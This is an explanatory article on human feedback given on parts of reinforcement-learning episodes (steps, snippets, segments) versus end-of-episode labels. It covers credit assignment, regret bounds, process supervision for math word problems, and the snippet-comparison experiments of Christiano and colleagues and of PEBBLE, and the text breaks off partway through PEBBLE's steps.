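# Human feedback on parts of an episode in reinforcement learning, and its effect on sample efficiency

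## What is feedback on part of an episode?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates how well it did, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers later. In the textbook setting, an engineer writes the formula that produces the number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the number comes from people's judgements instead, which can cover all or part of an attempt, or episode. A single judgement of the whole attempt, given once it is over, is called an end-of-episode label or outcome feedback. Intermediate feedback consists of judgements of pieces of the attempt, such as one second of a robot's walk or one line of a calculation. Its main attraction is that the program may need less practice to become good at its task.

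### States, actions and rewards

Much of the research uses one of two kinds of task. In the first, a simulated robot learns to move. For example, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained jointed figures in a physics simulator, including a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped. In the second, a language model (a neural network that continues text) solves a school math word problem line by line, as in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022).

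The same terms describe both the robot and the language model. At every moment the robot is in some state, roughly the position and speed of its limbs. It chooses an action, which is a set of forces at its joints, and the simulator calculates the next state. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In current systems the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and learning means changing those probabilities. An episode is one complete attempt. For the language model, Uesato and colleagues treat each line of the solution as an action. The state is the problem together with the lines written so far, the policy is the language model, and the episode ends when the model states its final answer.

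A reward is the number that belongs to a single step, and the return is what the rewards of an episode add up to. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the return of an episode τ with H steps as

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,R(s_h,a_h)$$

where s and a are the state and the action at step h. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The same sum over a shorter run of steps gives the return of a piece of an episode.

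In many tasks nearly all the rewards are zero. A word problem may give a reward of 1 for the right final answer and nothing for the steps before it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is among the hardest for reinforcement learning because points are so rare. An engineer can try to write a formula that gives rewards more often, but for many tasks nobody knows what to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what function of the robot's sensors would describe a properly scrambled egg. Most people would recognise one, though, and that is enough for them to give feedback. Zhang and colleagues compare such a person to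 a sports coach, who can help an athlete without being able to perform as well.

### What a judgement looks like

The simplest form of feedback is a thumbs up or thumbs down. A score, say from 1 to 5, is more detailed. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classes both as absolute feedback, because each judgement stands on its own. A comparison is relative, because the person says which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Christiano and colleagues hired raters to compare two short clips. The raters could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. The software left the pairs they could not compare out of its data.

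A person who gives scores has to use the same scale consistently over hundreds of judgements. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for robot movement. But a choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information. Some other forms of feedback convey much more, such as reward sketching, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe. In reward sketching, a person watches a recording and draws a curve with the mouse to show how well things are going at each moment.

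For written reasoning, annotators usually mark the first wrong step. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first line with a major mistake. A line had a major mistake if its content was incorrect or if a solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Uesato and colleagues then counted all the lines before the mark as correct, and the marked line and everything after it as incorrect. Feedback on the individual steps of reasoning is called process feedback.

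Projects differ in what they count as an error. The labelling instructions in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) define three labels. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify; a positive step also moves the solution forward; any other step is negative. In the project's second phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses the formal proof language Lean to derive step labels for mathematical proofs, marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a test set for error-finding, counts a missing justification as an error only if it damages the solution's validity. A true but unproved line can therefore be the first error in LeanPRM's data without counting as an error in ProcessBench. The LeanPRM team suspects that this mismatch explains most of its checker's shortfall on ProcessBench, but has not tested this directly.

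### Step, snippet and episode

Feedback also varies in how much behaviour it covers. The smallest unit is a step, such as one action in robot control, which lasts a fraction of a second, or one line in mathematics. A snippet, which many papers call a segment, is a short run of consecutive steps cut from an episode. Lee and colleagues used snippets of one second, and Christiano and colleagues used snippets of one to two seconds. The largest of the usual units is the whole episode. Metz and colleagues add feedback on an agent's behaviour in general ("you drive too fast") and treat unit size as a spectrum from a single action to everything the agent does. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) describes sentences, paragraphs and blocks of code as the natural units when a language model writes reports or programs. It also warns that pointing to parts may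 take the user more effort than giving an overall verdict.

The form of feedback and how much of an episode it covers vary independently. A person can give a thumbs up to a single step, a snippet or a whole episode, or compare two steps, two snippets or two episodes.

A model's solution to a math word problem, reported by Uesato and colleagues, shows how the unit of feedback matters. In the problem, Julia's boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The model had to work out how much water will be in the boat when she lands. She has 80 feet to row, so the correct answer is 16 litres. The model wrote nine lines and then its final answer.

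| Line | Content of the model's solution | Step labels | Snippet labels | Episode label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 feet take 16 seconds | correct | | |
| 2 | Speed: 20/16 = 1.25 feet per second | correct | | |
| 3 | The shore is 64 seconds away | correct | | |
| 4 | Distance: 64 × 1.25 = 80 feet | correct | lines 1–4: thumbs up | |
| 5 | 2 litres come in for every 10 feet | correct | | |
| 6 | So every 10 feet bring in 2/10 = 0.2 litres | incorrect (first mistake) | | |
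| 7 | Water comes in at 0.2 litres per second | incorrect | | |
| 8 | Over 80 feet: 80 × 0.2 = 1.6 litres | incorrect | | |
| 9 | The boat has taken on 1.6 litres | incorrect | lines 5–9: thumbs down | |
| Answer | 16 | incorrect | | right |

In the step labels, the annotator marked the error in line 6, where 0.2 litres should be the amount per foot. The model made a second error in line 8 but still gave the correct answer, 16, so a single label on the result records a success. The snippet labels, which are invented because the study collected no judgements of snippets, show only that there is an error somewhere in the second half.

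In a twenty-second episode, the robot might walk steadily for twelve seconds, trip, and then scramble over the finishing line. The end-of-episode label might be a thumbs up for finishing. A rater who compares snippets would prefer a second of the steady walk to the second with the trip. A step label would have to identify the joint command that made the foot catch, which could be hard to spot.

### The reward model

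No one can rate everything a learning program does. Christiano and colleagues point out that such programs may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could afford to pay a person to watch. Kaufmann and colleagues add that if a person supplied every reward, the learner would have to wait for each one. Most methods therefore train a second neural network, the reward model, on a limited number of human judgements. It predicts how good a piece of behaviour is, and the learner uses these predictions as its reward.

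In the system of Christiano and colleagues three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions so that, in each pair, the clip that the person preferred tends to have the higher total.

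The reward model gives a reward for every step, although the person judged only whole clips, and it does so even for behaviour that no person has seen. Christiano and colleagues collected human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied the rewards for the rest. Lee and colleagues get even more use out of the labels. Their program stores its past experience and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. A few new comparisons can therefore change what the robot learns from movements it made long before.

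In mathematics, a reward model takes the problem and the lines so far and estimates how likely those lines are to be correct. It supplies rewards for training and can also help choose among finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to select one. They trained some reward models on step labels and others on labels of the final answer alone, so using a reward model does not necessarily mean that anyone gave intermediate feedback.

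A reward model is an estimate, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this point about models that score reasoning steps, and contrasts them with checks that a program can carry out exactly. It also notes that researchers now also construct step labels automatically or derive them from formal verification tools, without annotators. In robotics, a scripted teacher can replace the human judge. It is a program that answers every comparison using the task's true reward function. Lee and colleagues used a scripted teacher for their main benchmark comparisons, which let them repeat each experiment ten times, and gave the feedback themselves for a smaller set of demonstrations.

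### Practice, labels and minutes

An efficient method may save practice, labels or human time. A method with high sample efficiency needs few episodes or steps of practice to reach a given performance. For a language model, practice means the solutions it writes during training. A method with high feedback efficiency needs few labels. Lee and colleagues distinguish sample efficiency from feedback efficiency and claim gains in both. Human time is measured in minutes or hours.

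The number of labels can be a poor measure of the human time spent giving them. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had people compare whole attempts, but used less than ten times as much human time, because a rater needed three to five seconds for the average pair of clips. The number also depends on what counts as a label. In the boat problem, a single mark on line 6 produces ten step labels, one for each line and one for the answer, though the annotator had to read the solution to place it. A scripted teacher can give thousands of labels without taking any human time, so an experiment that relies on one can measure feedback efficiency but not the human hours needed.

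Which saving matters most depends on what practice and labels cost. For their video-game experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage. Practice in the simulator was therefore slightly cheaper than labels, but practice on a physical robot takes real time and wears out the machine.

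The three can differ, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose two teams train the same robot to the same walking speed. One asks a person to judge whole episodes, which takes thirty seconds per label. The other asks for comparisons of one-second clips, which take four seconds each.

| | Whole-episode labels | Snippet comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 2,000 episodes | 500 episodes |
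| Labels | 200 | 1,000 |
| Human time | 100 minutes | about 67 minutes |

The snippet method needs a quarter as much practice but five times as many labels. It also takes less human time, but only if comparisons average under six seconds each. If the clips were confusing and each answer took nine seconds, the thousand comparisons would take two and a half hours.

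## Why might feedback on parts speed up learning?

When an attempt fails, the learner has to work out which steps were responsible, a problem called credit assignment. Labels on parts of the attempt narrow down the possibilities, which a single label on the whole attempt doesn't do. In simple models, the amount of practice this saves ranges from enormous to almost none, depending on the kind of label people give.

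### One verdict on ten steps

Suppose a task has ten steps. A program gets each step right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and an attempt succeeds only if all ten are right. About 10.7 per cent of attempts succeed (0.8^10). Attempts contain two wrong steps on average, but successful ones contain none, so failed attempts average about 2.2 wrong steps and 7.8 right ones. If the program receives only an end-of-episode label, it cannot tell which steps were wrong. If it reacts to each failure by making all ten steps less likely, it discourages three or four right steps for every wrong one.

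These mistakes average out because right steps sometimes appear in a success and wrong steps never do, but this takes many attempts. Suppose the program tries a new way of doing step 3, which raises that step's chance of being right from 0.8 to 0.9. With labels on step 3, the measured success rate should rise from about 80 to 90 per cent. With end-of-episode labels, it should rise from about 10.7 to 12.1 per cent, which is much harder to tell from luck. A common rule is to trust a difference once it reaches two standard errors. That takes about 100 attempts with each version of the step if step 3 is labelled, and about 4,500 if only the end of the episode is.

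Step labels therefore cut the number of attempts by a factor of about 45 in this case. They cut the number of labels by the same factor if the annotator looks only at step 3. If the annotator has to label all ten steps, each version takes 1,000 labels, which is still fewer than 4,500, though each attempt takes longer to judge.

We can also measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Failure is so common here that the end-of-episode label carries only about 0.49 bits, while ten step labels carry about 7.2. Marking only the first mistake, as annotators did for Uesato and colleagues, conveys about 3.2 bits. The gap widens as the task gets longer. With twenty steps, the end-of-episode label carries 0.09 bits and the step labels carry 14.4.

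The example favors step labels by assuming that each step is right or wrong on its own and that people can always tell which.

### Learning from one score per episode

A single score per episode can still be enough to learn from, if the episodes are varied enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner that receives the sum of all the rewards in an episode, along with a record of the states it visited and the actions it took. The learner estimates the individual rewards by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to scattered points. Suppose one episode contains actions A and B and scores 5, another contains B and C and scores 7, and a third contains A and C and scores 6. The only rewards that fit are 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. The method works because the episodes combine the actions in different ways. If A and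 B always occurred together, the learner could not work out their separate rewards, however many episodes it saw.

Theorists usually measure the cost of learning as regret, the total reward that the learner loses compared with acting optimally from the start. Over K episodes it is

$$\mathcal{R}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

where V* is the expected return of the best policy and the other term is the expected return of the policy used in episode k. A learner that never improves has regret that grows in proportion to K. Efroni and colleagues proved that with one summed score per episode, regret need only grow in proportion to √K. A hundred times as many episodes then bring ten times the total loss, so the average loss per episode falls to a tenth.

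The guarantee is weaker without step rewards. When the learner must also discover how an environment with S states, A actions and H steps works, the regret bound is about S^{3/2}A√H times the best possible bound for step rewards. Efroni and colleagues left open how much of this factor is necessary. They also warned about policy gradients, a popular family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly. With a single score, such an algorithm uses the same number to adjust the probability of every action in the episode. When good behaviour is hard to find by chance, the amount of practice the algorithm needs can grow exponentially with H.

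A thumbs up or thumbs down conveys less than a score. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, analysed a learner that receives one such label per episode. Their example is a robot that folds clothes, where it is easy to check the finished pile and hard to score each movement. They assumed that the chance of a "good" label follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

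$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The probability is one half at x = 0. The curve is nearly flat and close to 1 for large positive x, and nearly flat and close to 0 for large negative x. Regret again grows with √K, but the bound contains a factor that depends on how flat the curve gets and can be exponential in the size of the rewards. This is only an upper bound, so a better algorithm might avoid the exponential factor.

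### Cutting the episode into segments

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, supplied the missing lower bound and asked how much it helps to give feedback more often. They split each episode of H steps into m equal segments and gave the learner one label per segment, so the labels range from one at the end of the episode (m = 1) to one for every step (m = H). They analysed two kinds of label. A binary label is a thumbs up with probability μ(x), where x is the segment's total reward. A summed score is that total plus random noise from each step. In both cases the goal is to maximise total reward per episode.

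With binary labels, their upper bound on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where r_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, that one step can bring. Since H/m is the length of a segment, the exponent is half the largest total that a segment can have. Doubling the number of segments halves the exponent. Their lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better on the hardest problems:

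$$\Omega\!\left(\exp\!\left(\left(\tfrac12-c_0\right)\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{S\,A\,m\,K}\right)$$

Here c₀ can be any number between 0 and one half, and Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". The bound applies once the number of episodes is large enough.

The exponential comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid. In episodes of 100 steps with r_max = 0.5, a robot that earns 0.5 at every step totals 50, and one that earns 0.45 totals 45. Both almost always get a thumbs up, and the worse robot would get a thumbs down only about once in 3 × 10¹⁹ episodes. If each episode is cut into twenty segments of five steps, the segment totals are 2.5 and 2.25, and the chances of a thumbs up are 0.924 and 0.905. A learner can detect this small difference.

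The table extends this calculation to other segment lengths. The third column gives the factor in the upper bound, and the last two give the numbers of labels and episodes needed from each robot for the difference to reach two standard errors.

| Segments per episode | Steps in each | Factor in the upper bound | Chance of a thumbs up (better robot, worse robot) | Labels per robot | Episodes per robot |
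|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | nearly 1 for both | about 10²⁰ | about 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 20 | 148 | 0.99995, 0.99988 | 111,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 0.993, 0.989 | 3,800 | 380 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.924, 0.905 | 1,650 | 82 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.731, 0.711 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.622, 0.611 | 13,500 | 135 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few cuts. Going from 5 segments to 20 reduces the practice needed from 22,000 episodes to 82. Going from 20 to 100 slightly increases the number of episodes and multiplies the number of labels by eight. When each label covers a single step, the two robots differ by only 0.05 in reward, and both labels are nearly random. The lower bound shows a similar effect through its factor √m, which grows as the exponential shrinks.

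The enormous factor in the first row should be read with care, because regret can never exceed the number of episodes times the most that one episode can lose, and the lower bound for whole episodes in this example applies only after more than 10²¹ episodes. In practice, the factor means that a learner given only a thumbs up or down for each whole episode would learn almost nothing about such fine differences in any run of feasible length.

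Du and colleagues also ran simulations with H = 100, r_max = 0.5 and nine values of m from 1 to 100. For binary labels they used a small world of nine states and five actions, in which good states give a reward of 0.5 and bad states a loss of 0.5. The best action leads to a good state nine times out of ten, and any other action leads to a bad state nine times out of ten. Regret over 30,000 episodes, averaged across 20 runs, fell rapidly as the number of segments rose, with most of the change between 1 and 20 segments. A program generated the labels from the same sigmoid that the theorems assume, so the simulations test the mathematics and the algorithms but provide no evidence about how people judge.

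### Summed scores

With summed scores, the number of segments, m, hardly matters. The upper bound is proportional to SA√(HK), and m appears only inside a logarithm. Suppose each of the 100 steps in an episode adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A score for the whole episode then has a standard deviation of 10. If a rater scores twenty equal segments instead, each score has a standard deviation of about 2.2. But the learner's objective is the total for the episode, and the sum of the twenty scores again has a standard deviation of 10. The learner gets more observations, but each one covers less behaviour, and these two effects cancel when it estimates the episode's return.

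In a simulation with three states, five actions and 1,000 episodes, regret was almost the same for small m and slightly lower for large m, which fits the logarithm in the bound. However, the lower bound is proportional to √(SAHK), which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √(SA), or nearly four in the simulation. A benefit of that size from cutting episodes into parts would be consistent with both bounds.

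*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis by replacing the table of separate states with d known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner has to find the weights. The theory then applies to problems with too many states to list. The results still differ between the two kinds of label. With binary labels, the same exponential factor appears in the upper and lower bounds. With summed scores and a known environment, both bounds are proportional to d√(HK) apart from logarithmic factors, which closes the gap between them.

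Liu and colleagues also let the program choose where to cut each episode after seeing it. In their analysis of binary labels, equal segments gave the best guarantee, again because of the flat part of the sigmoid. A long segment loses more information than a short one saves. Their bound contains a penalty for each segment, equal to one over the slope of the sigmoid at the segment's largest possible total. For twenty steps with r_max = 0.5, the penalties add up to about 300 for two segments of ten steps, and about 1,820 for segments of fifteen and five. But they proved only an upper bound for unequal segments, and only for a known environment. A different algorithm or a sharper analysis might still show a benefit from cutting at well-chosen points.

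Many real labels fall between a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and an exact total for the episode. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proposes giving each whole episode one of a few grades, on the grounds that grades are easier for people to give than exact numbers and convey more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The two theorems on segments do not cover such labels, but splitting episodes into segments would probably help whenever most episodes get the top or bottom grade.

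### Where the model may not fit real raters

Regret adds up the reward lost in each episode, so it measures practice but doesn't account for the number of labels, which is m per episode for a learner with m segments. With binary labels, using more segments at first reduces practice so much that the total number of labels also falls, as the table shows. With summed scores, giving twenty scores per episode instead of one would multiply the number of labels by about twenty while leaving practice almost unchanged.

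A more serious doubt is that the model applies the same sigmoid to a segment of five steps and an episode of a hundred, which assumes that people judge the sum of everything they see against a fixed threshold of zero. A person who watches a long episode is more likely to judge whether it went well for its length. Suppose raters judge a whole episode by its average quality, on the same scale they would use for five steps. The two robots' chances of a thumbs up are then 0.924 and 0.905, however long the episode is. Telling the robots apart takes about 1,650 labels, whether those labels cover whole episodes or segments. Cutting each episode into twenty segments still reduces the practice needed from 1,650 episodes to 82, but it saves no labels, and the exponential advantage disappears.

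Raters may also raise their standards as the robot improves. If they came to expect a total of 47.5, they would give a thumbs up to 92 per cent of the better robot's episodes and 8 per cent of the worse robot's. A few whole-episode labels would then be enough to tell the two robots apart.

A comparison works much like such a moving standard, because the second clip sets the threshold for the first. In the usual model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the two totals counts:

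$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\mu\big(R(A)-R(B)\big)$$

If two whole episodes have totals of 50 and 45, the difference is 5 and the rater prefers the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. If two five-step segments have totals of 2.5 and 2.25, the difference is 0.25 and the rater prefers the better one only 56.2 per cent of the time. It would take about 250 segment comparisons to give as much confidence as a handful of whole-episode comparisons. In this example, short segments make comparisons less informative, whereas they make thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings more informative.

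The example leaves out credit assignment, however, because the difference is the same at every step. When two episodes differ in a hundred places, a preference between them does not show which differences mattered. Saturation can also return if the program picks badly matched pairs. Against an episode with a total of zero, both robots win every time, and the learner cannot tell them apart. A theoretical guarantee for whole-episode comparisons, discussed below, contains a factor exponential in the largest possible total. Shorter snippets would reduce that total. But the theorems of Du and colleagues do not cover comparisons, so their exponential benefit does not necessarily apply here. The best snippet length in practice has to be found by experiment.

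### An argument that outcome feedback is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, challenge the whole idea that judging the result is fundamentally harder to learn from than judging the steps. They consider offline learning, in which the program learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes and cannot try anything new. Each episode comes with its total reward. Their method has three stages:

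1. Split the recorded episodes into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the reward model whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals, by least squares.
3. Use this reward model to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half, and then run any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

The main theorem limits how far the fitted reward model can be wrong about a policy π. With n episodes of H steps, and total rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most of the order of

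$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where |R| is the number of candidate reward models, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and C measures coverage. Coverage describes how well the recorded episodes represent what the new policy would do. For every state and action, compare how often the new policy would get there with how often the recorded behaviour did. C is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy would take some action in 40 per cent of episodes and the recordings contain it in 10 per cent, the ratio is 4. If the recordings never contain it, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

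The ten-step task shows why it matters that C compares single steps. Suppose the recordings come from the program that gets each step right with probability 0.8, and the new policy gets every step right. If the state records only which step the program has reached, the largest single-step ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25. For whole episodes, the ratio is 1/0.107, or about 9.3. With a hundred steps, the single-step ratio is still 1.25, but the whole-episode ratio is about five billion. Jia and colleagues proved that the single-step ratio is enough for outcome feedback. Researchers had assumed that outcome feedback depends on the whole-episode ratio, because each total belongs to a whole episode.

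This is surprising because errors in a reward model might cancel. A model could overrate one step by 3 points, underrate another by 3, and still get every recorded total right. It would then overrate a new policy that takes only the overrated step. The proof relies on different episodes passing through the same states. Suppose two routes lead into a state, and the model overrates the first route by 3 points and underrates the second by 3. To get both totals right, it would have to underrate whatever follows that state by 3 after the first route and overrate it by 3 after the second. But the model gives the same rewards to the same later steps, whichever route came before, so at least one total must be wrong. The error can therefore be detected from the recorded totals, as long as the recordings visit the state often enough.

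The conclusion is that outcome feedback is statistically no harder than process feedback "up to polynomial factors in horizon" (the number of steps, H). For theorists, the important distinction is between polynomial and exponential growth, such as between H³ and 2^H. At 100 steps, H³ is a million and 2^H is about 10³⁰. But a polynomial factor can still make data too expensive to collect. In the bound above, the error contains H^{3/2}, so keeping it constant can require a number of episodes proportional to H³. If the length of the task doubles, the data needed can rise eightfold. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual increase may be smaller. A method that needed ten times as many episodes with outcome feedback as with process feedback would be consistent with the theorem.

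For comparisons of whole episodes, the corresponding bound contains a factor of e^{2V}, where V is the largest possible total reward. Jia and colleagues regard this factor as a basic property of the Bradley–Terry model. They treat V as fixed when they claim near-equivalence, but if longer episodes also have larger totals, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with length.

The theorem also assumes that someone has already collected suitable episodes, whereas a program that learns by trial and error has to find them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that explores with outcome feedback alone. When a small set of typical situations covers everything that the candidate policies might do, the algorithm needs only about H times as many episodes as a comparable one with step rewards. Without such coverage, the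 near-equivalence can fail. The paper constructs two-step tasks in which the reward depends on d hidden numbers, and the episodes needed grow exponentially in d with only the total reward, but in proportion to d² with step rewards.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses the reward model and the estimates of future reward together. They showed that a simpler approach, which first fits a reward model to the totals and then uses it to guide exploration, can fail. A mistaken reward model can lead the learner to places where it gathers no data that would correct the mistake, and in the worst case no amount of practice is enough to fix this.

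The theorem is least useful for language models, where process feedback is most actively debated. A language model's state includes everything it has written so far, so two different solutions almost never share a state that could expose cancelling errors. The ratio at the last step is then the ratio for the whole solution. It would be 9.3 instead of 1.25 in the ten-step task, and five billion with a hundred steps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the usual treatment of language models, in which each word fragment is an action.

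"Process" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in an annotator's work. The theorem compares the total reward with the individual rewards that add up to it. When a word problem rewards only the final answer, the true step rewards of a correct solution are zeros followed by a 1, so revealing them adds no information beyond the outcome. An annotator who marks line 6 as wrong does add information, because the mark shows that the solution contains an error at that step. Jia and colleagues treat that kind of step reward separately, using the change in expected success that each step brings.

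They suggest that if process feedback does better in experiments, the cause is probably the learning algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. This fits the earlier warning about policy gradients. Least squares can recover step rewards from varied totals, while a policy-gradient algorithm that applies each total to every action may need exponentially more practice. Labels on parts can greatly reduce the practice that algorithm needs, even when the totals contain all the information an ideal learner would need.

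## What did snippet feedback achieve in motion learning?

Researchers have taught simulated robots to walk, open doors and do backflips by comparing short snippets of their behavior, using between fifty and fifty thousand comparisons. Most of this work builds on two studies. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a person's choices between clips could replace a reward formula in deep reinforcement learning, where both the policy and the reward model are neural networks. Lee and colleagues showed in 2021 that robots could learn from fewer choices if they explored first and reused old experience. Neither study trained a robot on end-of-episode labels, so neither directly measures how much less practice a robot needs when it learns from snippets.

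### From clip comparisons to rewards

Earlier researchers had also trained programs on comparisons, but for simpler tasks, and some asked people to compare whole trajectories (complete records of an episode). Christiano and colleagues estimated that this would take about ten times as much human time per comparison as their own short clips. At four seconds each, a typical time for their raters, 700 clip comparisons take about 47 minutes. At forty seconds each, 700 whole-trajectory comparisons would take nearly eight hours. The estimate doesn't cover how many whole-trajectory comparisons a robot would need, and a choice between two long episodes can be more informative than a choice between two clips, as the Bradley–Terry example above showed.

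The reward model has to learn rewards for single steps from choices between clips. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model described above, where each clip's total is the sum of the rewards the network predicts for its steps. If the predicted totals are 3 for clip A and 2 for clip B, the probability that a rater prefers A is μ(3 − 2), or 0.73. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the predictions more.

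A single comparison shows only that the steps in clip A should have a higher total reward than the steps in clip B. The reward model can estimate the reward for individual steps because similar movements appear in many clips. If clips with a stumble keep losing comparisons, whatever else happens in them, the model learns to give the stumble a low reward. Recovering rewards from summed scores by least squares uses the same idea, but with scores as data instead of choices between clips.

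Because people sometimes press the wrong key, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. This assumption lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.71. It also caps every prediction at 0.95, which limits the effect of a single careless answer. The researchers also trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their predictions. To choose the next questions, the software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues described this selection rule as crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

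### Robots and video games without a reward formula

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks whose built-in rewards they hid from the program. For each task, a rater compared 700 pairs of clips. Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had read a short description of the task. Comparison runs used either 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher or ordinary reinforcement learning on the built-in reward.

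With 700 labels, the robots nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. With 1,400 scripted labels, they did slightly better than with the built-in reward. Human labels were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones. The built-in rewards depend on distances, positions and speeds, so they rate every step. Less than an hour of human choices could therefore guide learning roughly as well as an engineer's step-by-step formula. Such a formula is a demanding standard to meet, but the comparison doesn't show how robots with only end-of-episode labels would have done.

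People's judgements worked better than the built-in reward in two cases. In the first, a four-legged robot called Ant had to move to the right. Raters were told to judge first whether the robot was standing upright, and to consider its speed only if the two clips were tied on that. The robot learned much better from these labels than from scripted ones. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The second case was Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. A program that acts at random rarely overtakes, so it is rarely rewarded for doing so. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the program that learned from them beat A3C, a standard algorithm, trained on the game's own score. It did about as well as DQN, another standard algorithm.

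Both results fit the argument about credit assignment, because the raters gave credit for useful behaviour before it led to success. But on Ant, the raters followed a rule the researchers had written, and an engineer could have given standing up a larger bonus in the formula. Each human result also comes from a single training run, whereas the scripted results average five runs for robots and three for games, so some of the difference could be luck.

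The rest of the video-game results were more mixed. Raters answered 5,500 queries for each of seven Atari games. Their labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of scripted labels, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer scripted labels (3,300). Christiano and colleagues suggest several causes: raters made mistakes, different contractors applied different standards, and labels arrived at an uneven pace. On Qbert, a game of hopping between coloured blocks, the program never beat the first level with human labels, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

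Other tests changed one part of the method at a time, using scripted labels. One test trained the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on choices between two clips. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact total contains more information, probably because rewards vary so widely in size that a network has trouble fitting them. In another test, the labels covered only behaviour from the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had not been trained on examples of competent play, so it could not rate such play properly. For this reason, the full method keeps collecting new labels as the policy improves.

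Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours that had no reward formula. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, and Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Each took less than an hour of human time. In Enduro, the program learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars for much of an episode. The researchers gave all this feedback themselves and judged the outcomes from video.

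### How PEBBLE works

Christiano and colleagues trained their policies with policy-gradient methods that learn from fresh behaviour and then throw it away. They chose these methods because the reward model keeps changing, and old experience carries rewards that are out of date. The drawback is that the robot needs a great deal of practice, and people have to supervise the process for longer. The method of Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, keeps the old experience and corrects its rewards. It has five steps:

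1. **Explore.** Before anyone gives feedback, the robot spends 10,000 steps (about ten episodes) trying to reach unfamiliar states.
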